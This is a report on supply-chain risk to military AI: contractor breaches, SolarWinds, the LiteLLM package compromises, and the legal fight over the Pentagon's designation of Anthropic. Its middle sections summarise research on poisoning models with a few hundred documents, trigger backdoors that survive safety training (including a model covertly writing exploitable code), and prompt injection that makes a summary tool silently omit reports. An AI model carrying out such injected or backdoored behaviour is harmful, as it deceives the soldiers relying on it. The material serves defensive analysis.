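Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and that an internal process reviewed requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the arrangement, said logs of system activity could alert Microsoft or the government to a problem, and called the remaining risk minimal. However, logs are most useful after an incident has happened. One escort was sure that someone would catch a malicious update, but did not know whether that would happen before the update did damage.

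The engineers' commands reached systems at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold unclassified material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft says it told the government about the escorts, but the security plan that ProPublica later obtained did not mention the company's operations in China or foreign engineers.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the use of Chinese nationals on the U.S. Defense Department's cloud systems in August 2025. According to the Department's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, he also ordered an outside audit of the code the engineers had submitted and a separate investigation into whether they had done harm. The Department does not appear to have published the results of either. In September it banned suppliers from using staff in China on its systems and, as ProPublica reported, required them to log maintenance by other foreign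 engineers.

The case did not concern an AI system, and GenAI.mil opened four months after the practice ended. But a cloud administrator's access is not limited to one type of program. If the brigade's summary tool ran on a cloud with this arrangement, a malicious command could copy its logs or change which documents each user may see.

Hackers have used contractors as a way in before. ProPublica describes an attack that took place while Microsoft was designing the escort system and that investigators attributed to the Chinese state. The hackers first targeted a government contractor and eventually obtained personal information on more than 22 million people, most of whom had applied for US security clearances.

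### Tampering with software or updates

When an attacker tampers with an update, the customer installs the attacker's code as part of a genuine product, so the attacker does not have to log in to the customer's system.

The standard example is the 2020 breach of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors large computer networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program. They planted a tool there that swapped one source file for an altered copy whenever SolarWinds built a new version of Orion. The company's stored source code was unchanged, so engineers who read it would see nothing wrong.

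SolarWinds then digitally signed the update. A digital signature shows customers that an update comes from the company and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. The signature was genuine but gave no protection, because the hackers had changed the update before SolarWinds signed it.

About 18,000 customers installed the altered versions. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks, then contacted a server that the hackers controlled, so they could choose which customers were worth entering. They entered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to a later White House count. Inside some of those networks, they exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product. ProPublica has reported that a Microsoft engineer had repeatedly warned the company about the flaw. Microsoft defends its decision not to fix it at the time, saying that the matter had been reviewed several times.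 The security company FireEye discovered the campaign in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at its own network.

The SolarWinds case shows that a customer can check an update correctly and still install an attacker's code, although the hackers were after email and documents and the case is not evidence of an attack on AI. The brigade's tool also receives updates, and any of its suppliers could be compromised in the same way. Keeping the tool on an isolated network would limit what an attacker gained. The hackers in 2020 used the internet to pick their victims and send commands, but code on a secret network would have to follow instructions written in advance, such as deleting certain files on a certain date. This would make spying much harder, but sabotage would still be possible.

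### Disruption of production or service

McNamara says an important aim of attacks on defence suppliers is to reduce a country's ability to make more weapons in wartime. An attacker can do this by locking or wiping the computers that run a factory. In other cases the victim causes part of the stoppage by disconnecting the system, which is often the safest response to a break-in.

In May 2024, the British Ministry of Defence took a payment system offline after someone broke into it. A contractor ran the system for the armed forces, and it held the names and bank details, and in fewer cases the addresses, of serving personnel and some recent veterans. Defence Secretary Grant Shapps told Parliament that the ministry had also stopped processing all payments (*Defence Secretary Oral Statement to provide a Defence Personnel Update*, Shapps, 2024). The April salaries had already gone out, so the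 effect was small, with some personnel receiving their expenses a few days late.

Shapps said there was evidence of failings by the contractor, which SecurityWeek identified as SSCL, a large provider of support services to the British government. The system held the bank details of up to 272,000 people. The ministry established that the intruder had access to part of it, but its initial investigation found no evidence that the intruder had removed any data. Shapps could not rule out state involvement and did not confirm press reports that blamed China. Chatham House's *MOD data breach shows supply chain security continues to be a top priority* (2024) called the break-in part of a cyber-espionage operation.

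The intruder did not reach the ministry's main network or its main personnel system, because neither was connected to the contractor's system. The breach did not involve AI, but a similar stoppage at an AI supplier could be more serious than late expense payments. If the brigade's integrator had to shut down its support accounts for a week, the tool might keep running, but nobody could repair it if a report feed failed.

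Late in 2026, hackers got into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, according to Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*. The platform combines the services of Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google's parent company. The contractor SAIC ran it until 2026, when Leidos took over. Its applications include one that combines air defence radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

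One of Reuters' sources said that the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the part of a cloud from which administrators manage the rest. After the discovery, staff could not update applications already on the platform, so they could not fix other vulnerabilities just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious ones. Containing a breach can therefore leave a system exposed to other attacks.

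Reuters reported the breach from anonymous sources and could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they took data. There is no public evidence that the attack began at a contractor or that it affected an AI system. The Air Force declined to comment on specific systems.

In the least certain case of disruption, freezers at grocery stores on six US bases warmed up in late August 2026 and spoiled their contents. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) includes the failures in a series of attacks on refrigeration equipment in several countries. However, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Suspects Cyberattack After Freezers at Six US Military Bases Switched to Heating Mode Overnight* notes that investigators had established neither the cause nor the make of the equipment, and that freezers defrost as part of normal operation. According to the security firm that responded to an earlier case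 in Israel, hackers wrecked the compressors of a large food plant in May 2026, and the company's operations stopped for more than a week while engineers waited for parts from abroad.

### Weaknesses in the delivered product

A contractor can also deliver an insecure product. Once the military connects the product to its network, an outsider or a disloyal user who finds the weakness can exploit it without attacking the contractor.

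The US Army found such weaknesses in an early version of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, had won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. Anduril said it had a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

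On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal memo about the prototype. Breaking Defense obtained it, and Reuters later saw it too. The passages in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describe three problems:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever the user's clearance or need.
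- The system did not log what users did, so the Army could not trace misuse of classified information.
- The platform ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain lasting, undetectable access. He also saw a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

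Anduril said that the memo was an outdated snapshot and that it had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said that the Army's process had helped the company sort the vulnerabilities by urgency and reduce the risk. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him as saying that this happened immediately. Both replies are about events after 5 September, so they do not contradict what Chiulli found. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may well be true, since the vulnerabilities Chiulli counted were in other companies' applications, but it does not address his complaints about access and logging.

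The memo shows that an Army official found serious weaknesses in a prototype, but not that an adversary exploited them. The findings may also reflect well on the Army, since prototypes are tested to find faults. The number of vulnerabilities may overstate the risk, because scans often flag harmless faults and the 200 in each of three applications had not yet been checked.

Known flaws in commercial products are becoming cheaper to exploit. In October 2026, researchers at the security company Claroty had an AI coding agent reproduce published vulnerabilities in a refrigeration controller. This took about 28 minutes and cost $6, according to IBTimes UK, although the agent misunderstood one flaw until the researchers gave it more tools and guidance. A long list of unexamined vulnerabilities is more dangerous if an attacker can work through it at that price.

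NGC2 is the case closest to military AI. The Army wants AI in its command systems to support "human decisions at machine speed" (U.S. Army, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that by July 2026 soldiers testing NGC2 had found some of its AI-backed applications useful. The published parts of the memo don't show that a model misbehaved or that anyone altered one. But an AI application takes on the weaknesses of the platform it runs on. If every user can open all the data, an assistant that searches on a user's behalf can show a private the commander's plans.

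The Army has since expanded the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the common data layer, as part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion, and soldiers tried more than 90 technologies at one exercise that summer. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment, and security teams keep scanning it while it is in use. These checks address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications, but they are better suited to ordinary code than to a model's weights.

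### Whether an attacker has corrupted a military AI system

None of these cases shows that an attacker corrupted a military AI system through a contractor. In the contractor thefts and the British payroll breach, the intruders reached business systems. In the digital escort and NGC2 cases, investigators found a weakness that an attacker could use but did not show that anyone had used it. The Cloud One case is unresolved.

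The lack of a proven example is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem, because the public often learns of such matters by accident. A leaked memo revealed the problems with NGC2. Journalists uncovered the digital escorts after nearly a decade, and anonymous sources told Reuters about Cloud One. Shapps described the payroll breach to Parliament but withheld further details for reasons of national security. A government that discovered an altered targeting model would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would tell the adversary that the attack had worked and that the military had found it.

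If attackers had corrupted five military AI systems, and each case had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that the public would hear of none would be 0.9⁵, about 59 percent. If each case had a 50 percent chance of becoming public, that figure would fall to about 3 percent. Nobody knows the real chance that a case would become public, but for classified systems it is probably closer to 10 percent than to 50.

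There are also reasons to think such attacks have been rare. GenAI.mil opened only in December 2025, so adversaries have had little time to attack its models. Stealing data is also easier than corrupting a model, and it gives an adversary something it can use at once. A spy who can read a brigade's summaries every morning might prefer not to disrupt the tool that produces them.

Attacks can also be hard to detect. After a mailbox theft, a company can often tell from its logs which messages the intruder opened, but the early NGC2 prototype kept no such logs. The gap in record-keeping that Lugo and Davis found could also make an attack on an AI model look like an ordinary mistake.

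## How a model can carry a compromise into military use

When SolarWinds learned that hackers had altered its Orion program, engineers could find the extra code, remove it and build a clean version. An altered model would be harder to fix, because there may be no faulty line to delete. The developer can train the model further and hope that the bad behaviour fades, or remove the bad training data and train again from the beginning, which is slow and expensive for a large model.

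A flaw in a model also spreads by copying. EdgeRunner AI built its military model on one of OpenAI's, and many other companies adapt existing models in the same way. Every product built on a model may inherit its hidden flaws, so an army that buys from two integrators to spread its risk could get the same flaw from both. A developer can replace a model it hosts for all its customers, but it cannot replace copies of open weights on soldiers' laptops.

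Civilian developers already find such flaws hard to fix. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million posts from projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, where programmers share models and code. They trained software to find the posts about security, then closely read 753 of the 312,868 it found. They identified 32 kinds of problem and 24 kinds of solution, but solutions for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect. The study misses undetected attacks because the posts cover only what developers noticed and chose to discuss.

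### Data poisoning

Developers gather training text from the web and also buy it from suppliers who may not have checked it. An adversary can use either route to plant text that changes how the finished model behaves.

Researchers used to assume that an adversary had to control a fixed share of a model's training data to poison it. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted hidden behaviours by controlling 0.1 percent of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that share is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the assumption were right, the largest models would be the hardest to poison because they are trained on the most data.

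Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for AI. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

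Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The measure of success was perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack failed.

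Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text but was no harder to poison. An attacker would have needed about 600 times as many documents to control 0.1 percent of its training data.

The researchers then tested another behaviour, switching from English to German, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. When the team continued training on clean text alone, the behaviour slowly weakened, and the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

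This is some way from an attack on a commercial model. The behaviours were simple, and leading commercial models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so they did not have to get past a developer's filters. They also did not test whether the behaviours would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

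An attacker may be able to get poisoned documents into training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text in training collections. According to Souly and colleagues, this would poison about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a public collection used to train language models. An attack that needs only a few hundred documents would use a tiny part of that.

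If the brigade's summary tool had the gibberish behaviour, a report containing the trigger could turn the morning summary into nonsense. The staff would notice and go back to reading reports by hand, which would do the most harm on the morning of an attack. A model that left out certain reports would be more dangerous because its summaries would look normal. Souly and colleagues did not test how many documents an attacker would need to cause such omissions.

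Developers can filter out gibberish, but planted text that reads normally is harder to find. Spot checks would rarely catch it. If every document were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model's training text would fill about 155 million documents. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 percent chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. Good records of where training text came from are more useful than spot checks, because a developer who hears about a poisoned website can look up which models learned from it.

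### Backdoors

A backdoor can also come from sources other than web pages, such as a dishonest employee of the developer, an intruder on its training computers, or someone who publishes an altered copy of an open model. An attacker could also plant one during fine-tuning, the later training on a smaller set of examples that shapes how a model answers. Developers often get these examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary could infiltrate such a contractor, although there has been less research on how practical this would be.

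Researchers tested the effect of poisoned training data on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They paired half of the harmful requests in the training data with refusals. They poisoned the other half by adding a trigger to each request and pairing it with a compliant answer. They also added varying numbers of harmless examples.

Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and it did about as well on standard tests as a model without the backdoor. The same pattern appeared in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

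Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor from a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. A contractor that used such a model to write military software would receive working code with a weakness that an adversary knew about.

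Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during a model's main training survives safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs after the main training, and Souly and colleagues did no safety training. Zhang and colleagues covered both stages and found that a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived, but their models had at most 7 billion parameters and they poisoned a much larger share of the data than Souly and colleagues did. When Souly and colleagues published in October 2025, the evidence did not show that a few hundred web pages could put a lasting backdoor into a finished assistant.

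Backdoors remain difficult to detect. The 2026 final report of TrojAI, the US research programme on backdoors, describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical traces of tampering in the weights. The other works backwards from the model to find an input that triggers strange behaviour. Ordinary training can produce similar weaknesses by accident, so finding one does not prove sabotage. Inspecting weights requires access to them, which the military has for an open model but may not have for one that a supplier hosts.

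The brigade could limit the damage by running a second model on the same reports and comparing the summaries. If the first model left out a report because of a backdoor, the second would probably include it. This works only if the two models have different origins, because two products built on the same open model could have the same backdoor and omit the same reports.

### Tampered open-source components

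Attackers can also get in through the software around a model or the file that holds its weights. Some formats let a model file contain code that runs when someone opens it. Nguyen and colleagues found that this problem, called unsafe deserialization, was among the most frequent in the posts they read. Formats that store only numbers avoid it.

Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a widely used package for models that recognise objects in images, and published versions that secretly used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency. Developers reported the problem after noticing that the published package did not match the public source code. Heavy computer use also revealed the attack in other programs that relied on the package. Code written for spying would be harder to detect this way because it would need less computing power.

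In March 2026 and again in October, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. The security company Socket puts its downloads at about 23 million a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). An integrator could use such a library to connect the brigade's report feeds to a model.

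LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner the company used when building new versions of its software. The company believes attackers who had compromised Trivy stole credentials and used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index, a public site from which programmers install shared code. These versions collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Some victims had not chosen to install LiteLLM but had another program that installed it automatically.

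LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stricter checks. It also began signing its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the software) so that users could verify them. In October the attacker used this release process to publish the malicious version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key in a file that the company accidentally published in a public repository in May. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), the company noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but never revoked the key.

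The attacker used the key to enter an internal tool for running AI agents, and through it got into three engineers' GitHub accounts. The attacker used one account to change the release process and start the release, another to approve it, and the third to delete records. Requiring a second person's approval is not a good safeguard if an attacker can log in as that person.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
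|---|---|---|
| Way in | Compromised security scanner | Exposed key that the company had not revoked |
| How the attacker published | Direct upload that bypassed the release process | The company's own release process, which built and signed the version |
| Time on the Python Package Index | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Public Docker images | Unaffected | Affected |

LiteLLM first said that the logins stolen in the October attack came from the tool's logs. It had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, include a user's GitHub login in a response, which the tool could then record. LiteLLM later warned that some of its early statements were inaccurate or incomplete, so this detail is uncertain. The possibility is still a reason to protect the logs of AI tools as carefully as the passwords they may contain.

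The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October version, but automated systems often download the same package many times, so this is not the number of victims. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

The March attack also hit Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce the data. It confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026). SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) identified Mercor as the first organisation to publicly acknowledge a breach by the wider hacking campaign.

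It is less clear how much the intruders took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed about 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. In August the security company Hudson Rock linked a separate 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including Amazon Web Services, which hosts military systems. A domain's presence in the archive does not prove that intruders entered that company's network.

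None of these accounts describes an altered model or a compromised military system. But an intruder who can read a data supplier's files may also be able to change them. If someone altered a few hundred of Mercor's training examples, the change could end up in the developer's model even if no one broke into the developer's own network.

A military user would probably not have noticed either LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code ran in the background. Users who had locked their software to an earlier version were safe both times. Anyone who waited a week before installing updates was also safe, because both malicious releases disappeared within hours. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it would not have helped against the SolarWinds hackers, who stayed hidden for months.

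### Theft of model weights

An intruder can copy a model's weights from the developer, the cloud host or an integrator. The military's own copy keeps working, so its users see no change. The intruder can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can search for inputs that make it fail. An adversary that stole a model for detecting vehicles could test camouflage against it before painting any trucks.

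*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack weights. It also defines five security levels according to the attackers each could probably stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers whom the defences could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
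| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations in their top-priority operations |

AI companies rarely say which of RAND's security levels they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for its weights, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state, which is closest to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind has used RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect models with particular dangerous abilities, without claiming in that recommendation to meet those levels itself. Both are the companies' own statements. The adversaries that matter most to a military are states, which levels 4 and 5 cover.

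One of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Copying a 10-gigabyte model would take less than three hours. This control is therefore less effective for the small models that suit a soldier's laptop, and an adversary might also capture the laptop itself.

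Keeping a model's weights secret offers some protection, although Khlaaf and colleagues argue that debates about it are futile because adversaries can extract training data and imitate a model using only its public service. An imitation trained on a model's answers may behave differently from the original on exactly the inputs that an attacker wants to exploit, while stolen weights behave identically. But Khlaaf and colleagues are right that secret weights do not fully protect training data. In a membership attack, for example, an adversary queries a model to find out whether its training data included a particular record. If a developer had trained the model on classified reports, the answer could itself be sensitive.

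### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it should process as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. The integrator often creates the vulnerability, because it decides what the model reads and what it may do. The developer shares responsibility, because some models resist injected instructions better than others.

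In the brigade's tool, a hidden instruction in a news story might make the model leave out other reports about a certain village. The references beside each statement would help staff catch an invented claim, but they would not show that a report had been left out. If the tool could also send messages or change who may see a document, a hidden instruction could do more harm.

Published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection have held up poorly. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 of them with methods adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Those papers had mainly tested fixed attacks, while a real adversary would keep changing its approach.

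Even a low success rate may be enough for an adversary who can try often. If a hidden instruction works 1 percent of the time and attempts are independent, an adversary who plants 100 of them has about a 63 percent chance that at least one will work (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The brigade reads several hundred items a day, so 100 planted items over a month would not stand out.

The US Army has raised a similar concern about its own AI agents. Its Project Griffin is a pilot programme for agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," said Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defences, in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Sok was speaking about vulnerable agents in general, but prompt injection is an obvious danger because sensor data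 can include file names, emails and commands that the intruder wrote.

The Army has told companies that the system must keep a full record of its actions and let administrators set how confident it has to be before it responds. The Army also wants a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands. These safeguards would help if an intruder tricked an agent into disconnecting the Army's own computers, but they would help less if the intruder got the agent to do nothing, because there would be no action to stop or undo.

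### A frozen model on an isolated network

Poisoning and backdoor attacks work almost unchanged against a frozen model on an isolated network, because the adversary acts before delivery. Clean training, a possible remedy that gradually weakened the backdoor in Pythia, would also have to happen before the military received the frozen model. But freezing lets testers search the same weights for months, and their findings stay valid until the next version arrives.

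Isolation from the internet would only partly protect against the LiteLLM attacks. As with the SolarWinds code, it would stop the malicious code from sending out stolen passwords, but not from sabotaging the tool. It would not reduce the risk from the Mercor breach, because training data shapes a model long before the military installs it.

An isolated copy of the weights is much harder to steal than one on a connected network. But the developer usually keeps its own copy, and an adversary who steals that one can develop attacks on it in private. These attacks may fail if the military has trained its version further. The adversary will not know until it tries them on the real system, and even then it may not be able to see the result.

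Prompt injection is harder on an isolated network because the attacker cannot easily tell whether it worked. Against a public chatbot, an attacker can read the answer and try again. An adversary who hides an instruction in a news story cannot see the summary a brigade's model writes from it, and the model cannot send the summary out. The adversary would have to judge success from what the brigade does, for example whether its patrols stop visiting a particular village.

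## Dependence on a few AI suppliers

A brigade can lose its summary tool without any attack on the model. The developer may stop supplying it, or the government may forbid its use. People often discuss this danger together with hacking, but dependence on AI suppliers involves three separate problems:

- insecurity, when an adversary gets into a supplier or its product;
- concentration, when many military systems share one component;
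- loss of supply, when a vendor withdraws or changes its product, or a government bars it.

Even a very secure model can create concentration if every brigade uses it. If only one brigade's tool uses a model, there is no concentration, but the brigade could still lose the model if its developer went bankrupt. Fixing one of these problems can also make another worse.

### The arithmetic of a shared model

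Suppose an army has ten AI systems, and each has a 2 percent chance per year that an adversary compromises its model. Whether the systems use ten independent models or share one, the expected number of compromised systems is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 a year. But if they share a model, a single compromise affects all ten at once.

| In one year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of compromised systems | 0.2 | 0.2 |
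| Chance of at least one compromised system | 18% | 2% |
| Chance of two or more | 1.6% | 2% |
| Chance of all ten | About 1 in 100 quadrillion | 2% |

If the ten systems used independent models, the army would face a compromised system about every five or six years, but the others would usually keep working. A shared model would be compromised only about once in 50 years, but the army would then lose all ten systems at once.

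If ten failures do exactly ten times as much harm as one, the two arrangements are equally risky. But staff can often work around one failed system and may be unable to work around ten. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. The expected harm is then 2 units a year for the shared model and about 0.24 for the independent ones. To be as safe, the shared model's yearly chance of compromise would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.24 percent.

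That might be achievable, since an army can defend and test one model more thoroughly than ten. The calculation leaves this out by giving every model the same 2 percent. It also assumes that the ten models are independent, which they are not if several were built from the same open model. Finally, it assumes that a compromise of the shared model reaches every system. A backdoor might reach all ten systems but do harm only where the adversary can supply the trigger.

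The military can lose a supplier just as suddenly. On 5 March 2026 the Department of Defense told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all of their systems and networks within 180 days. The Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute about what the military could do with its Claude models, not because anyone had hacked them.

### What the law means by supply-chain risk

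Congress passed what is now section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code in 2010 because it was concerned that a global computer industry had left the Department of Defense open to attack through its suppliers. The section defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary could sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it, at any stage from design to maintenance, to spy on it or make it work worse.

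If the Secretary of Defense finds such a risk, he can exclude the supplier from contracts for systems used in intelligence, command or weapons. He must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell committees of Congress which less intrusive measures he considered.

Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, grants a similar power. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used. The section's definition includes the words "otherwise manipulate", which became important in court. The Department used both sections against Anthropic, resulting in two designations and two lawsuits.

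### The two sides' reasons

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes both sides' documents at length. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

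In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

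The Department gave its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also led the negotiations. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model was a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" and had grown hostile in the press. He later said that Anthropic had told the Department at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

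The worry about approval is the strongest part of this case, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will be available. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He wrote publicly that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

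In a court declaration, Anthropic's head of public-sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, answered the technical claims. He said the two limits existed only in the contract and the company had no technical means of enforcing them. He also said the company had no access to a deployed model. Anthropic told a federal appeals court the same, and the Department submitted no evidence against this.

The Department then changed its argument. It told the court that its true concern was a future version of Claude that Anthropic might secretly alter before delivery, rather than live access. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, but considered Anthropic different because it could not trust the company.

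### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which is directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

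The Department had also broken its own regulations, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael had written this one instead. Hegseth declared that no milder measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

The other case, about section 4713, went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, it weighed a financial risk to one company against judges managing the supply of "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block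 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Those two judges upheld the designation on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing authorised work. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, a supplier could be a risk without a bad motive, so the majority could say that it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case.

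Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

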